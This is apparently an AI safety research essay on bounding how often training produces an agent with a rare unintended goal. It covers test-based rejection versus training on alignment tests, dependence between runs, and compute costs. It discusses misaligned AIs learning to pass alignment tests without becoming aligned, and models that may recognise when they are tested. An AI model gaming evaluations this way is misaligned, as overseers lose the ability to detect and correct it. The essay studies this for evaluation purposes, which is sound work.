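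Testing the agent adds information that counting runs can't provide, and the two work well together when the team has only a bound on the rate. After 100 clean runs, the rate p could be as high as 3%. At that rate, an agent that passes the test has about a 0.3% chance of having the goal. Lowering the bound to 0.3% by counting alone would take about 1,000 clean runs. But if the agent has the goal in a form the test can't detect, passing is no evidence that the agent lacks it.

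### Rejecting agents or training them to pass

When an agent fails a test, the developer can discard it and train another, or use the test as a training signal so that future agents pass. Matt MacDermott argued on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, that the two responses have very different effects. In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI (one with the intended goals), but only 10% of the ideas work. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. A small change to a misaligned AI's weights would be enough to make it pass.

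If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects the misaligned AIs to learn to pass without becoming aligned. An AI that passes would then still be only 10% likely to be aligned. He admits that this expectation is a guess about how training behaves and doesn't follow from the numbers.

If the developer instead tests each finished AI and replaces any that fails with one trained on another random idea, the result does follow. The odds that an AI is aligned start at 10:90. An aligned AI is nine times as likely to pass, so among AIs that pass, the odds are 90:90, a 50% probability of alignment. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The test works reasonably well if the strangers don't know about it in advance, but not if a poster offers a million pounds for the translation and they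 have time to look it up.

He accepts that rejection achieves little with a weak test and a bad list of ideas. If 1% of the ideas work and aligned AIs are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Several independent tests together could do much better.

A reply on the same site, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on the test can change the share of AIs that are aligned as well as the test's accuracy. Both matter because the odds that an AI is aligned, given that it passed, are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence from a pass. Training on the test may make it worthless but still produce more aligned AIs, especially if it happens early, before an AI's values have settled and before it can cheat. In MacDermott's example, training on the test would be the better choice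 if it raised the share of aligned AIs from 10% to more than 50%, even if every misaligned AI then passed.

Only 18% of the AIs in the example pass, so the developer needs about 5.6 attempts on average, which would cost about $56 billion at the reply's illustrative price of $10 billion per attempt. A developer who can afford only one attempt may have to use the AI whether or not it passes, and would then care mostly about the share of aligned AIs.

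The reply's last objection is that the attempts aren't independent. The ideas come from the same community and may share the same flaws, so each failure is evidence that the remaining ideas are worse than they seemed. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work and an even chance that none do, which still averages 10%. An AI that passes on the first attempt is 50% likely to be aligned, but one that passes only after ten failed attempts is about 19% likely to be. The reply recommends using failures to learn which ideas to abandon, rather than retrying until something passes.

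MacDermott's argument is stronger for repeated runs of one recipe than for a list of untested ideas, because every run has the same p. Following it also means discarding few agents when the goal is rare. With a rate of 0.2% and the test from the earlier example, the developer would discard only 1.2% of agents, and an agent that passed would have a 0.02% chance of having the goal. If training on the test taught every agent with the goal to pass, that chance would go back up to 0.2%. To make up for this, the training would have to reduce the rate at least tenfold. It might, but the developer could no longer use that test to find out. The developer should therefore keep at least one good test out of training.

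Rejection can also gradually turn into training. MacDermott concedes that developers usually use earlier test scores to decide what to try next, rather than choosing at random. A developer who adjusts the recipe after every failure may end up with one that is good at producing agents that pass. The new recipe has its own p, and the test may be less sensitive for its agents.

### Many releases

Developers retrain their agents regularly, so a risk acceptable for one release may not be acceptable for a long series. If each release is an independent run of the same recipe, the chance that at least one of m releases has the rare goal is 1 − (1 − p)^m. At a rate of 0.2%, this is 2% for ten releases and 18% for 100. A developer whose only evidence is 100 clean runs can't rule out a rate of 3%, at which ten releases would have a 26% chance of including an agent with the goal. Copies of one agent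 count as a single release, because they all have the same goal.

Testing every release greatly reduces the risk of deploying an agent with the goal if the test can detect it. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, an agent that passes has a 0.02% chance of having the goal, so the risk of deploying at least one such agent over 100 releases falls from 18% to 2%. If the test can't detect the goal, the risk stays at 18% no matter how carefully the developer tests.

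The developer can't rely on results from an earlier release either. Chang and colleagues compared 91 templates for getting language models to comply with harmful requests. When two models differed only in the seed used for the final safety training, the same template worked best on both in 67% of pairs. When the models came from separate runs of the full training on the same data, this fell to 27%. A developer who retrains from scratch and tries only the attack that worked best last time may therefore miss the new model's main weakness.

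## Are repeated runs independent draws from the same recipe?

Runs of a recipe are independent draws only if all of the recipe's random choices are redrawn for each run. Researchers rarely do this with language models because training one from scratch is expensive, so they usually repeat only the last stage. Even with small agents in mazes, which choices vary between runs depends on what the seed controls.

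### What a seed changes

A seed starts a random number generator, and the training software uses the resulting numbers for some choices but not others. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments, the seed set the initial weights and the training levels. In DataDecide, a public collection of language models, it set the initial weights and the order of the training text. When Chang and colleagues trained some of these models further, the seed for that stage set only the order of the examples. Two studies that each report using 100 seeds may therefore have varied different parts of training.

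All runs share whatever the seed leaves fixed. Suppose a recipe generates 200 mazes at random, but a team generates them once and reuses them in every run to save time. If these mazes happen to favour a proxy goal, they do so in all the runs. The count then estimates the rate for these 200 mazes, which may be far from the rate for a fresh set. (BERT-base failed far more often once Choi and colleagues changed its data and shortened its training.)

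Some randomness comes from the hardware, and no seed controls it. Graphics processors, the chips that train most networks, can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. Chang and colleagues started three runs of a language model with one billion adjustable weights, using the same seed, code and settings. After one step, 93 to 96 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed, by a few parts in a million. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. They also repeated one training run in full, for 69,369 steps. The distance between the final weights of the original and the repeat was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds.

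On ordinary hardware, the same seed may lead to the rare goal in some runs and not in others. A team that finds an agent with the goal should therefore keep its weights rather than rely on the seed to reproduce it. For the same reason, p isn't simply the share of seeds that lead to the goal, as it would be with fully deterministic software.

### Starting every run from one pretrained model

Language models go through a long stage of training on general text, called pretraining, before a short fine-tuning stage. A common shortcut is to repeat only the fine-tuning, starting each time from the same pretrained model, as McCoy and colleagues did 100 times with BERT.

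Each pretrained model has its own rate, the chance that a new fine-tuning run on that model produces the rare goal. The recipe's rate p is the average of these rates over all the models pretraining might have produced. Fine-tuning one model 500 times measures that model's rate well, but doesn't show how much the rates of other pretrained models differ from it.

Suppose 2% of pretraining runs yield a model that picks up the rare goal in half of its fine-tunings, and the other 98% yield models that never do. The rate for the whole recipe is 1%. A team that fine-tunes one pretrained model 500 times has a 98% chance of seeing no cases, and it would then calculate a 95% upper bound of 0.6%, which is below the true rate. A valid 95% bound would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. In the remaining 2% of experiments, the team would see about 250 cases and conclude that half of all runs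 learn the goal. If the team had pretrained a new model for each of the 500 runs, its chance of seeing no cases would have been below 1%.

The 0.6% bound from the 500 runs is valid for further fine-tunings of the same pretrained model, but it doesn't apply to a new model pretrained with the same recipe. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) describe this in *The MultiBERTs* as the difference between a particular artifact and the procedure that created it.

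### How many independent runs are dependent runs worth?

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance between runs that comes from differences between their pretrained models. If ρ is 0, runs that share a pretrained model are no more alike than any two runs, and if it is 1, they always have the same outcome. For a rare goal, ρ is roughly the chance that a run has the goal given that another run from the same pretrained model has it. In the example above, ρ is about 0.5.

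To see what ρ does to a count, score each run 1 if it has the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one score is v = p(1 − p), and two runs that share a pretrained model have a covariance of ρv. The average of m runs from one pretrained model then has the variance

(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For m independent runs it would be v/m. Sharing a pretrained model therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so n runs, with m from each pretrained model, are worth only

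n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. This is the effective number of runs. If all the runs come from one pretrained model, it can never exceed 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.5, 500 fine-tunings of one model are worth about two independent runs.

For the MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the text. They fine-tuned each model five times on each task, which gives 125 runs per task. Knopov and Shvai calculated ρ for the accuracy of these runs and found 0.38 on two tasks, judging a sentence's sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The 125 runs are then equivalent to 125/(1 + 4 × 0.38), or about 50, independent runs. If none of the 125 had a rare goal, the upper bound on its rate would be about 6%, compared with 2.4% if the runs were independent.

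| ρ | Effective number of runs | Upper bound after 125 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 0.13 | 82 | 3.6% |
| 0.38 | 50 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 25 | 11.3% |

The effective number is exact for the variance of an average but only approximate for a count of zero. It seems to be conservative here. If ρ is 0.38 and all the cases come from a minority of pretrained models that share the same rate, calculating the chance of 125 clean runs directly gives an upper bound of 5.0%.

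The ρ of 0.38 is for accuracy, which averages over hundreds or thousands of test examples and varies a little in every run, whereas a rare goal is absent from nearly all runs. On a third, similar task with a much smaller test set, Knopov and Shvai found a ρ of only 0.13, which they could barely distinguish from zero. A team that has found no cases can't estimate ρ for the goal, because 125 clean runs look the same whether the cases would have been scattered or clustered.

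The bound in the last row of the table is valid whatever ρ is. If none of 25 pretrained models produces the goal in any of its five fine-tunings, then at most 11.3% of pretrained models would produce it at least once in five fine-tunings. The rate p can't be higher than this, because every run with the goal belongs to a set of five that contains at least one case.

A team that finds an agent with the goal can estimate ρ by fine-tuning the same pretrained model again, say 20 times. If the goal is rare and about half of the new runs produce it, ρ is around 0.5. If none of them do, the pretrained model probably had little effect on whether the first agent acquired the goal.

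Dependence between runs has changed at least one published estimate. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) looked for test examples on which the largest of five sizes of BERT does worse than the smallest. They pretrained ten models of each size and fine-tuned each model five times. When they treated the 50 runs per size as independent, they estimated that the largest size was worse on at least 6% of examples. The estimate fell to about 4% when they combined the five fine-tunings of each pretrained model into one prediction per example, which left ten independent sets of predictions per size.

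### How ρ depends on the behaviour

For individual yes-or-no answers, which resemble a goal label more than accuracy does, ρ is the proportion by which sharing a pretrained model reduces disagreement between runs. Sellam and colleagues found that two runs from different pretrained models disagreed on 9.9% of the sentence pairs in the second task, while two runs from the same pretrained model disagreed on 6.4%. That makes ρ about 1 − 6.4/9.9, or 0.35.

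Sellam and colleagues also tested these runs on sentence pairs like those McCoy and colleagues used, where the word-overlap shortcut and similar ones fail. Runs from different pretrained models disagreed on 18.1% of the pairs, and runs from the same pretrained model disagreed on 11.7%. Sellam and colleagues point out that this gap of 6.4 percentage points is wider than the earlier 3.5. But both kinds of disagreement are higher on these examples, and ρ is again 0.35. Pretraining and fine-tuning both seem to influence whether a model uses the shortcut.

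In the models of Zhong and colleagues, the same calculation gives a ρ of 0.33 for the smallest version of BERT and 0.15 for the largest. A different fine-tuning seed changed 7.2% of predictions in the smallest and 8.6% in the largest, while a different pretraining seed changed between 10.1% and 10.7% at every size. The pretraining seed therefore mattered less in the largest model than in the smallest, but these models are all tiny by current standards and the trend may not continue.

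The results for a gender bias score were very different. Sellam and colleagues trained five small classifiers on top of each of the 25 pretrained models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely their errors correlated with the real share of women in each occupation. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretrained model. Averaged over its five classifiers, a pretrained model's score had a standard deviation of 0.11, but it would have been 0.05 if pretraining made no difference. The variance is therefore about 4.8 times what it would be for independent runs. Setting this equal to 1 + 4ρ gives a ρ of 0.96, although both standard deviations are rounded and any value above about 0.7 would fit. At 0.96, the 125 runs provide only as much information as 26 independent runs.

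### The 150 models of Chang and colleagues

Chang and colleagues made the most direct test of how much the pretraining run matters for safety behaviour. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three DataDecide models with different pretraining seeds. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around its safety training 20 times. The researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse, which gave them a profile of each model's weak points.

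The correlation between two models' profiles, corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt, averaged 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run. It averaged 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. Changing the pretraining run therefore lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets.

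The result also held in several checks. The gap between the first two correlations was slightly larger in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and about the same with different safety data. The gap also remained when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves instead of relying on the automated judge. Using a model's profile, the researchers could pick out its sibling from the same pretraining run among 75 candidates every time, but they could identify the dataset only 24 times out of 50.

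However, these correlations are less relevant to a yes-or-no label than they look. When a model failed on a prompt at least 90% of the time, its sibling from the same pretraining run also reached that failure rate in only 75% of cases, and a model from another run on the same data did so in 61%.

How often a model fails overall is also a separate question from where it is weak. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models in overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. These figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for the dataset's share is 12% to 70%). The dataset is part of the recipe, so its share reflects differences between recipes. Fixing the recipe leaves the other 51% of the variance, of which the pretraining run accounts for 32 percentage points, so ρ is about 0.63 (32/51).

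One model therefore gives a poor estimate of its recipe's failure rate. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they ranked the datasets in the reverse of the order given by the full set of models 23.4% of the time. The standard error of a dataset's average failure rate was 3.44 percentage points with one model and 1.99 with three separately pretrained models. If ρ is 0.63, using three models from a single pretraining run would lower the standard error only to about 3.0 points.

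### Is it the seed or the run?

Models from the same pretraining run share both a seed and trained weights, and either might explain why they are so alike. To separate the two, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more on their own hardware with its original seed, then gave the new models the same safety training.

The three pretraining runs with this seed produced models with an average correlation of 0.844. On the same dataset, the average was 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for models from one run, so repeating the seed closed only about 18% of the gap. If the seed were responsible, the reruns should have matched the original almost perfectly. On harmless prompts, the reruns were slightly less alike than runs with different seeds.

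They also trained two models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with the original. Sharing either one made no detectable difference. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for models that shared neither. All of these reruns copy a small number of DataDecide runs on one dataset, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

Two full training runs on ordinary hardware can therefore be counted as nearly independent draws, even if they share a seed. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model are not independent draws from the full recipe, because they all inherit the results of one pretraining run, including the effects of its hardware.

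### Why does pretraining matter more in some studies?

Knopov and Shvai found that fine-tuning seeds explain more of the variance in the MultiBERTs' accuracy than pretraining seeds do, on all three tasks they examined. In Chang and colleagues' models, the pretraining run matters more than the later seed. Part of this conflict comes from comparing different kinds of measures. Accuracy is an overall rate, so its ρ of 0.38 should be compared with the 0.63 for overall failures, not with the correlations between profiles. The 0.63 is so imprecise that the two results may not disagree.

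If the difference is real, one likely explanation is how much the later stage leaves to chance.

| Outcome | What varies between runs that share a pretrained model | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the MultiBERTs on three tasks | A new output layer and the order of examples, with all weights retrained | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| Overall failure to refuse | The order of examples only, with all weights retrained | 0.63 |
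| Gender bias score of the MultiBERTs | A small classifier, with the pretrained weights left unchanged | 0.7 to 1 |

In the first row, each fine-tuning run started with a randomly initialized output layer and could change the whole network. The safety training also changed the whole network but added no new random weights. The classifiers in the last row couldn't change the pretrained network, so any bias in it remained.

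The behaviour itself could also be responsible. Fine-tuning rewards accuracy on the task, which pushes every run towards similar behaviour regardless of how it started. It neither rewarded nor punished gender bias, so differences from pretraining could persist. If so, ρ could be high for rare goals too, because training doesn't penalise them either. The shortcut examples count against this explanation, since ρ was no higher there than on ordinary examples. The existing studies can't separate the two explanations, because the behaviour and the type of later training vary together across them.

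### Which stage must a team repeat?

The answer depends on which future runs the claim is about:

- A claim about further fine-tunings of an existing pretrained model requires repeating only the fine-tuning, from that model.
- A claim about a recipe that includes pretraining requires a new pretraining run for each independent draw.
- A claim about a recipe that generates its own data or levels at random requires generating them again in each run.
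- A claim about a whole family of recipes, such as all those that use a certain method of safety training, requires several recipes that differ in the ways the family allows.

For the second claim, one fine-tuning run per pretrained model may be enough. When Knopov and Shvai kept only one of the five fine-tuning seeds, leaving 25 of the 125 runs, the variance in accuracy stayed within 20% of its value for the full set. They caution that this checks only the variance, not the extremes of the distribution, where a rare goal would be. How to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and fine-tuning also depends on how much of it each run uses.

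When ρ is unknown, the cautious choice is to count pretrained models instead of runs. A developer with 500 clean fine-tunings of one model then has a sample of one for the whole recipe, and the upper bound on the rate is 95%. The developer can justify a lower figure only with some other reason to think that pretrained models resemble each other.

Dependence also changes the risk from a series of releases. In the earlier example, where 2% of pretrained models pick up the goal in half of their fine-tunings, ten releases with separate pretraining runs would have a 9.6% chance of including at least one with the goal. If all ten came from one pretrained model, the chance would be only 2%, but about five of them would have the goal when that happened, so the expected number of releases with the goal is the same. A developer who finds the goal in one release should therefore first check the others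 from the same pretrained model.

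## How does the cost of training limit the estimate for large models?

If one run costs c and a team has a budget of B, it can afford n = B/c runs. When none of them produces the rare goal, the rule of three gives an upper bound of

U ≈ 3/n = 3c/B

If a team with budget B trains independent agents at a cost of c each and none has the unintended goal, the 95% upper bound on the goal's frequency is about 3c/B. This is the tightest bound the team can get by counting independent runs on that budget, since a single case raises it to about 4.7c/B. A team that needs the bound to be no higher than ε therefore needs a budget of at least about 3c/ε. The cost c should include testing each agent as well as training it.

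Training one agent in the original yellow-line maze took about 40 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Ramanauskas and Şimşek cut this to about 40 GPU-minutes by simplifying the maze, so their 512 white-line agents needed about 340 GPU-hours in total. In the original maze, 512 agents would have needed about 20,500 GPU-hours, and 340 would have been enough to train only eight. By the rule, eight clean runs give a bound of 31%, compared with 0.6% for 512.

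### From seconds to millions of GPU-hours

Small fine-tuning jobs need the least compute. In the recipe-card study, Choi and colleagues took about 7 seconds to fine-tune and evaluate BERT-base once, and 2.6 minutes for Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Running the larger model's recipe 59 times took about 2.6 hours. All 2,124 runs in their main experiment took about 30 GPU-hours, less than it took to train a single agent in the original maze. Each run used at most 2,000 training examples, and for the larger models the researchers trained only a small set of added weights.

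Turning a pretrained model into a finished assistant takes far more computation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model whose developers continued training an existing one. They recorded about 53,000 GPU-hours for the released version, including about 17,200 for fine-tuning on examples and 763 for the final run of reinforcement learning. Repeating only that last run 59 times would take about 45,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as all the other recorded work combined.

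Pretraining takes even more compute. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports 530 GPU-hours for a 70-million-parameter model and 5,700 for a one-billion-parameter model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 6,300 GPU-hours on newer chips for a three-billion-parameter model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a total of about 250,000 GPU-hours for an open language model and puts the cost at €500,000.

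The largest open models need a rough estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V4-Pro in April 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives its training data as 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

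6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 170 times the total for EngGPT2, and it leaves out everything after pretraining. It would take about 6.5 million GPU-hours at the speed per chip of the three-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, or over 40 million at EngGPT2's much lower average speed. Outsiders can't do this calculation for a closed model if its developer publishes neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training data.

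The table shows what it would cost to reach bounds of 5%, 1% and 0.1% if no run produced the goal.

| What the team repeats | One run | 59 runs (5%) | 299 runs (1%) | 2,995 runs (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning job, BERT-base | 7 seconds | 7 minutes | 35 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| Small fine-tuning job, Qwen3-14B | 2.6 minutes | 2.6 hours | 13 hours | 130 hours |
| Agent in the simplified maze | 40 minutes | 39 hours | 199 hours | 2,000 hours |
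| Agent in the original maze | 40 hours | 2,400 hours | 12,000 hours | 120,000 hours |
| Final reinforcement learning of the Indic model | 763 hours | 45,000 hours | 228,000 hours | 2.3 million hours |
| Pretraining, 1 billion parameters | 5,700 hours | 336,000 hours | 1.7 million hours | 17 million hours |
| Pretraining, 3 billion parameters | 6,300 hours | 372,000 hours | 1.9 million hours | 19 million hours |
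| Full training of EngGPT2 | 250,000 hours | 15 million hours | 75 million hours | 750 million hours |
| Pretraining of DeepSeek V4-Pro (estimate) | 6.5 million hours | 380 million hours | 1.9 billion hours | 19 billion hours |

All times are for a single graphics processor. The processor differs between rows, so small differences in time mean little, but the longest time in the table is more than three billion times the shortest.

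At €2 per GPU-hour, 299 runs of EngGPT2 would cost about €150 million. For V4-Pro, a developer with 100,000 chips running at the assumed speed would need over five months for 59 runs, more than two years for 299 and about 22 years for 2,995. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call such experiments on frontier models "infeasible". A very rich developer willing to train nothing else for months might be able to establish a bound of 5%, but not one of 0.1%.

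Training on longer contexts takes more compute, even when model size stays the same. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), pretraining a model with 259 million parameters took about 28 GPU-hours with a context of 512 tokens and 83 with a context of about 32,000. A fixed compute budget therefore allows about a third as many runs at the longer context, which roughly triples the bound.

### What a few seeds can show

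The same study used five seeds for its smallest model, which had 20 million parameters, and three for each of the larger ones, which had up to 750 million. If none of the runs showed a rare behaviour, the bound would be 45% for the smallest model and a weaker 63% for each of the larger ones.

Safety papers often use equally few seeds. Brown and Young, Schreiber and Goldstein, and *Why2Speak* each use one to three. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven language models to answer sensitive questions more helpfully without becoming less safe, and they list a single fine-tuning seed, 42. One run without the unintended goal gives an upper bound of 95% on the goal's rate. These studies were not designed to estimate the rate of a rare goal, so using few seeds was not a mistake, but their results can't rule one out.

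Some researchers say that computing power limits them. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a study of reward hacking, describes its experiments in general as limited by "modest compute resources (a single desktop GPU)". In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) say that training many seeds is "prohibitively expensive at large scales" and that studies of how performance changes with model size usually plot one run per size.

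Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers on counting and addition, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. Results from one seed could therefore be misleading, because with the same recipe the skill could appear suddenly or gradually as the model grew, depending on the seed. In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

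For larger models, they used less compute per run by starting from pretrained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training, 80 times for each mix of training data. This is a good way to test whether later training can lead to different outcomes, but the 80 runs inherit nearly all of their starting weights from one pretraining run. If none of them had a rare goal, the bound of 3.7% would apply only to further runs made in the same way.

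A few runs can, however, show that a goal is common. If half of all runs learn it, three runs have an 88% chance of including at least one case. If all three learn it, the 95% lower bound on the rate is 37%. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor also doesn't have to repeat every run behind a published failure rate to challenge it, because a few runs that fail far more often than claimed are strong evidence against it. Suppose a developer claims a rate of at most 1%. If an auditor trains five agents and two have the goal, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a result like this would occur at most about once in 1,000 audits if the claim were true.

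### Dividing a budget between pretraining and fine-tuning

When fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, a team can get more information by fine-tuning each pretrained model several times. The best number of fine-tuning runs per model depends on the two costs and on ρ, which measures how similar runs from the same pretrained model are.

Suppose pretraining costs c₁ and each fine-tuning costs c₂. A team that pretrains g models and fine-tunes each one m times spends g(c₁ + mc₂). The variance of the observed share is

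(v/gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where v = p(1 − p), as before. Spending the whole budget means that g = B/(c₁ + mc₂). Putting this into the variance and multiplying out gives

(v/B) × [c₁(1 − ρ)/m + mc₂ρ + c₁ρ + c₂(1 − ρ)]

Only the first two terms in the brackets depend on m. The first falls as m grows, because more fine-tunings average out the randomness of that stage. The second rises, because money spent on fine-tuning is no longer available for new pretrained models. Their product is the same for every m, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

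m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

*EngGPT2* reports about 4,000 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and alignment and about 246,000 for everything before that, so c₁/c₂ is about 61. If ρ is 0.63, as estimated for overall failures to refuse in Chang and colleagues' models, the formula gives m = 6. The table compares three ways to spend 2.5 million GPU-hours, enough to train the full model ten times.

| Pretrained models | Fine-tunings of each | Total runs | Effective number of runs | Approximate bound if all are clean |
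|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 563 | 563 | 1.6 | 85% |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 13 | 21% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 26% |

The first plan produces by far the most runs but the least information about the full recipe. The second has one fewer pretrained model and 44 more runs, which lowers the bound from 26% to 21%. The improvement is small because most of the money still goes to pretraining.

Fine-tuning each pretrained model a few times risks little and could tighten the bound considerably, so the team doesn't need to know ρ exactly to benefit. With ρ at 0.63, anything from 3 to 12 fine-tunings per model gives an effective number of about 12 or 13 independent runs. If runs from the same pretrained model were completely alike, the second plan's bound would be 28%, only slightly worse than the 26% from ten separate models. If they were fully independent, it would be 5.4%.

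The advantage disappears when the later stage takes a lot of compute. For the Indic model, the developers used about 35,000 GPU-hours for continued pretraining and 18,000 for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed. With the same ρ, the best m is about one, so the team should repeat both stages every time. Even then, all of its runs would share the existing model that the developers started from.

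A team also has to repeat pretraining when a method aims to align a model from the start. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes one such method, which adds reflections that make up about 0.55% of the training text. The reflections add little compute to a run, but each independent run of the larger model still takes 6,300 GPU-hours. One variant of the method has an extra stage near the end. Repeating only that stage would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, which saves less than the same shortcut does for EngGPT2.

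### Will falling costs solve the problem?

Training a model to a given level of skill gets cheaper over time, so a recipe that is too expensive to repeat today may be affordable in a few years. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes an attempt to match Qwen2-1.5B, a model from 2024, for less than $5,090, using about 22,500 hours on consumer graphics cards. At that price, 59 runs would cost about $300,000 and 299 runs about $1.5 million, which a government or large company could easily afford.

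Puro-2B was trained to match the older model's performance, but with a different recipe, which has its own rate of producing agents with the rare goal. To estimate the rate for the older recipe, a team would need its original data and code as well as cheaper chips.

Falling costs help even less with the newest models. The bound depends on c/B, the share of the budget that one run uses. If chips become ten times cheaper and the developer trains a model that needs ten times as much computation, this share stays the same. A developer that spends a tenth of its yearly computing budget on its newest model could repeat the recipe only ten times, even if it spent the whole year's budget on this, and the best possible bound would be 26%.

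By the time the recipe is cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times, the developer has probably replaced it. The old rate may not apply to the new model, because outcomes can change with size. Zhao and colleagues used the same data mix for both of their pretrained models. The smaller model's runs split into two groups, one of which failed to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, while every run of the larger model scored around chance or better. Repeating the old recipe is still useful if people continue to use it, but the results arrive too late to inform the decision to release the new model.

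### Runs that are already paid for

Some organisations train many similar models anyway. A fine-tuning service applies one procedure to each customer's data, a company may retrain its model whenever new data arrive, and several hospitals may use a shared recipe to train models on their own patients' records. Choi and colleagues note that a service controls the computing power and has logs of every run, including those that customers never see. For such a service, counting the models with the unintended goal mainly adds the cost of testing them.

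Each customer's data make a new recipe, so a count across customers estimates an average of many rates. Suppose a service tests the models of 1,000 customers and none has the rare goal. If these customers are a fair sample of future ones, the upper bound on the average is 0.3%. One customer in 500 could still have data that produce the goal every time. The customers' models also share a pretrained model, so the bound is weak evidence about models trained after the service replaces that pretrained model.

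Developers also produce spare runs while they search for good settings. For example, according to Choi and colleagues, BERT's creators recommended a fine-tuning procedure that tries all 18 combinations of three settings. The 53,000 GPU-hours for the Indic model exclude tests, retries and discarded runs. Testing the models from spare runs for a rare goal would take little compute compared with training them, provided the developer has kept the weights. But runs with different settings belong to different recipes, and a model from a run stopped early may not have had time to learn the goal. Only completed runs of the final recipe count directly towards its rate, and the largest models may have just one.

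## Can cheaper evidence replace full training runs?

A team that can't afford hundreds of full training runs could instead train smaller models, repeat only the end of training, simulate new runs from a few real ones, or use statistical methods designed for rare events. Each option relies on an assumption that is hard to check for the model the team cares about.

### Smaller models

Small models take so little compute that a team could train hundreds of them at each of several sizes, measure how often the goal appears, and extrapolate to a larger size. This works only if the rate changes regularly with size. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained 250 models of each size on counting and 200 of each size on addition, changing only the seed.

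In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and counts from one to the other. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then has to handle sequences of 60. One-layer models were nearly perfect at familiar lengths, but none could handle the longer sequences, whatever their width. Their 250 runs without a success give an upper bound of 1.2% on their success rate, yet about 75% of runs with two layers succeeded. A rare goal could appear just as suddenly as models grow if it requires an ability that small models lack, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

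The share of successful runs can also change direction. As the four-layer counting models were made wider, this share fell and then rose again, while the successful runs kept getting better. A trend fitted to the narrower models would have wrongly predicted a further fall. In the addition task, where success meant at least 20% accuracy on 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits, the share rose mostly gradually and would have been easier to extrapolate.

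An outcome that is common in a smaller model can also disappear in a larger one. Zhao and colleagues partly reset two Qwen2.5 language models and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better.

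The 1.5-billion-parameter model split at lower shares of questions but not at 10%. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one twice. The number of runs is also unclear, since the main text gives 80 for each mix and an appendix gives 20 for the larger model. With no failures, the upper bound on the larger model's failure rate at 10% would be 3.7% with 80 runs and 14% with 20.

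Another of their experiments is closer to a choice between goals. Small language models learned to turn English statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In every training example, moving the first auxiliary gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and only the main-clause rule gives a correct one.

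Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on such sentences, and few followed the correct rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, which means they had learned the first-verb rule. Some runs learned this rule even when all the other training sentences were of the type that encourages the correct one. A team that tested only three-layer models would probably have found none that consistently followed the wrong rule, because those models were too small to learn either rule properly.

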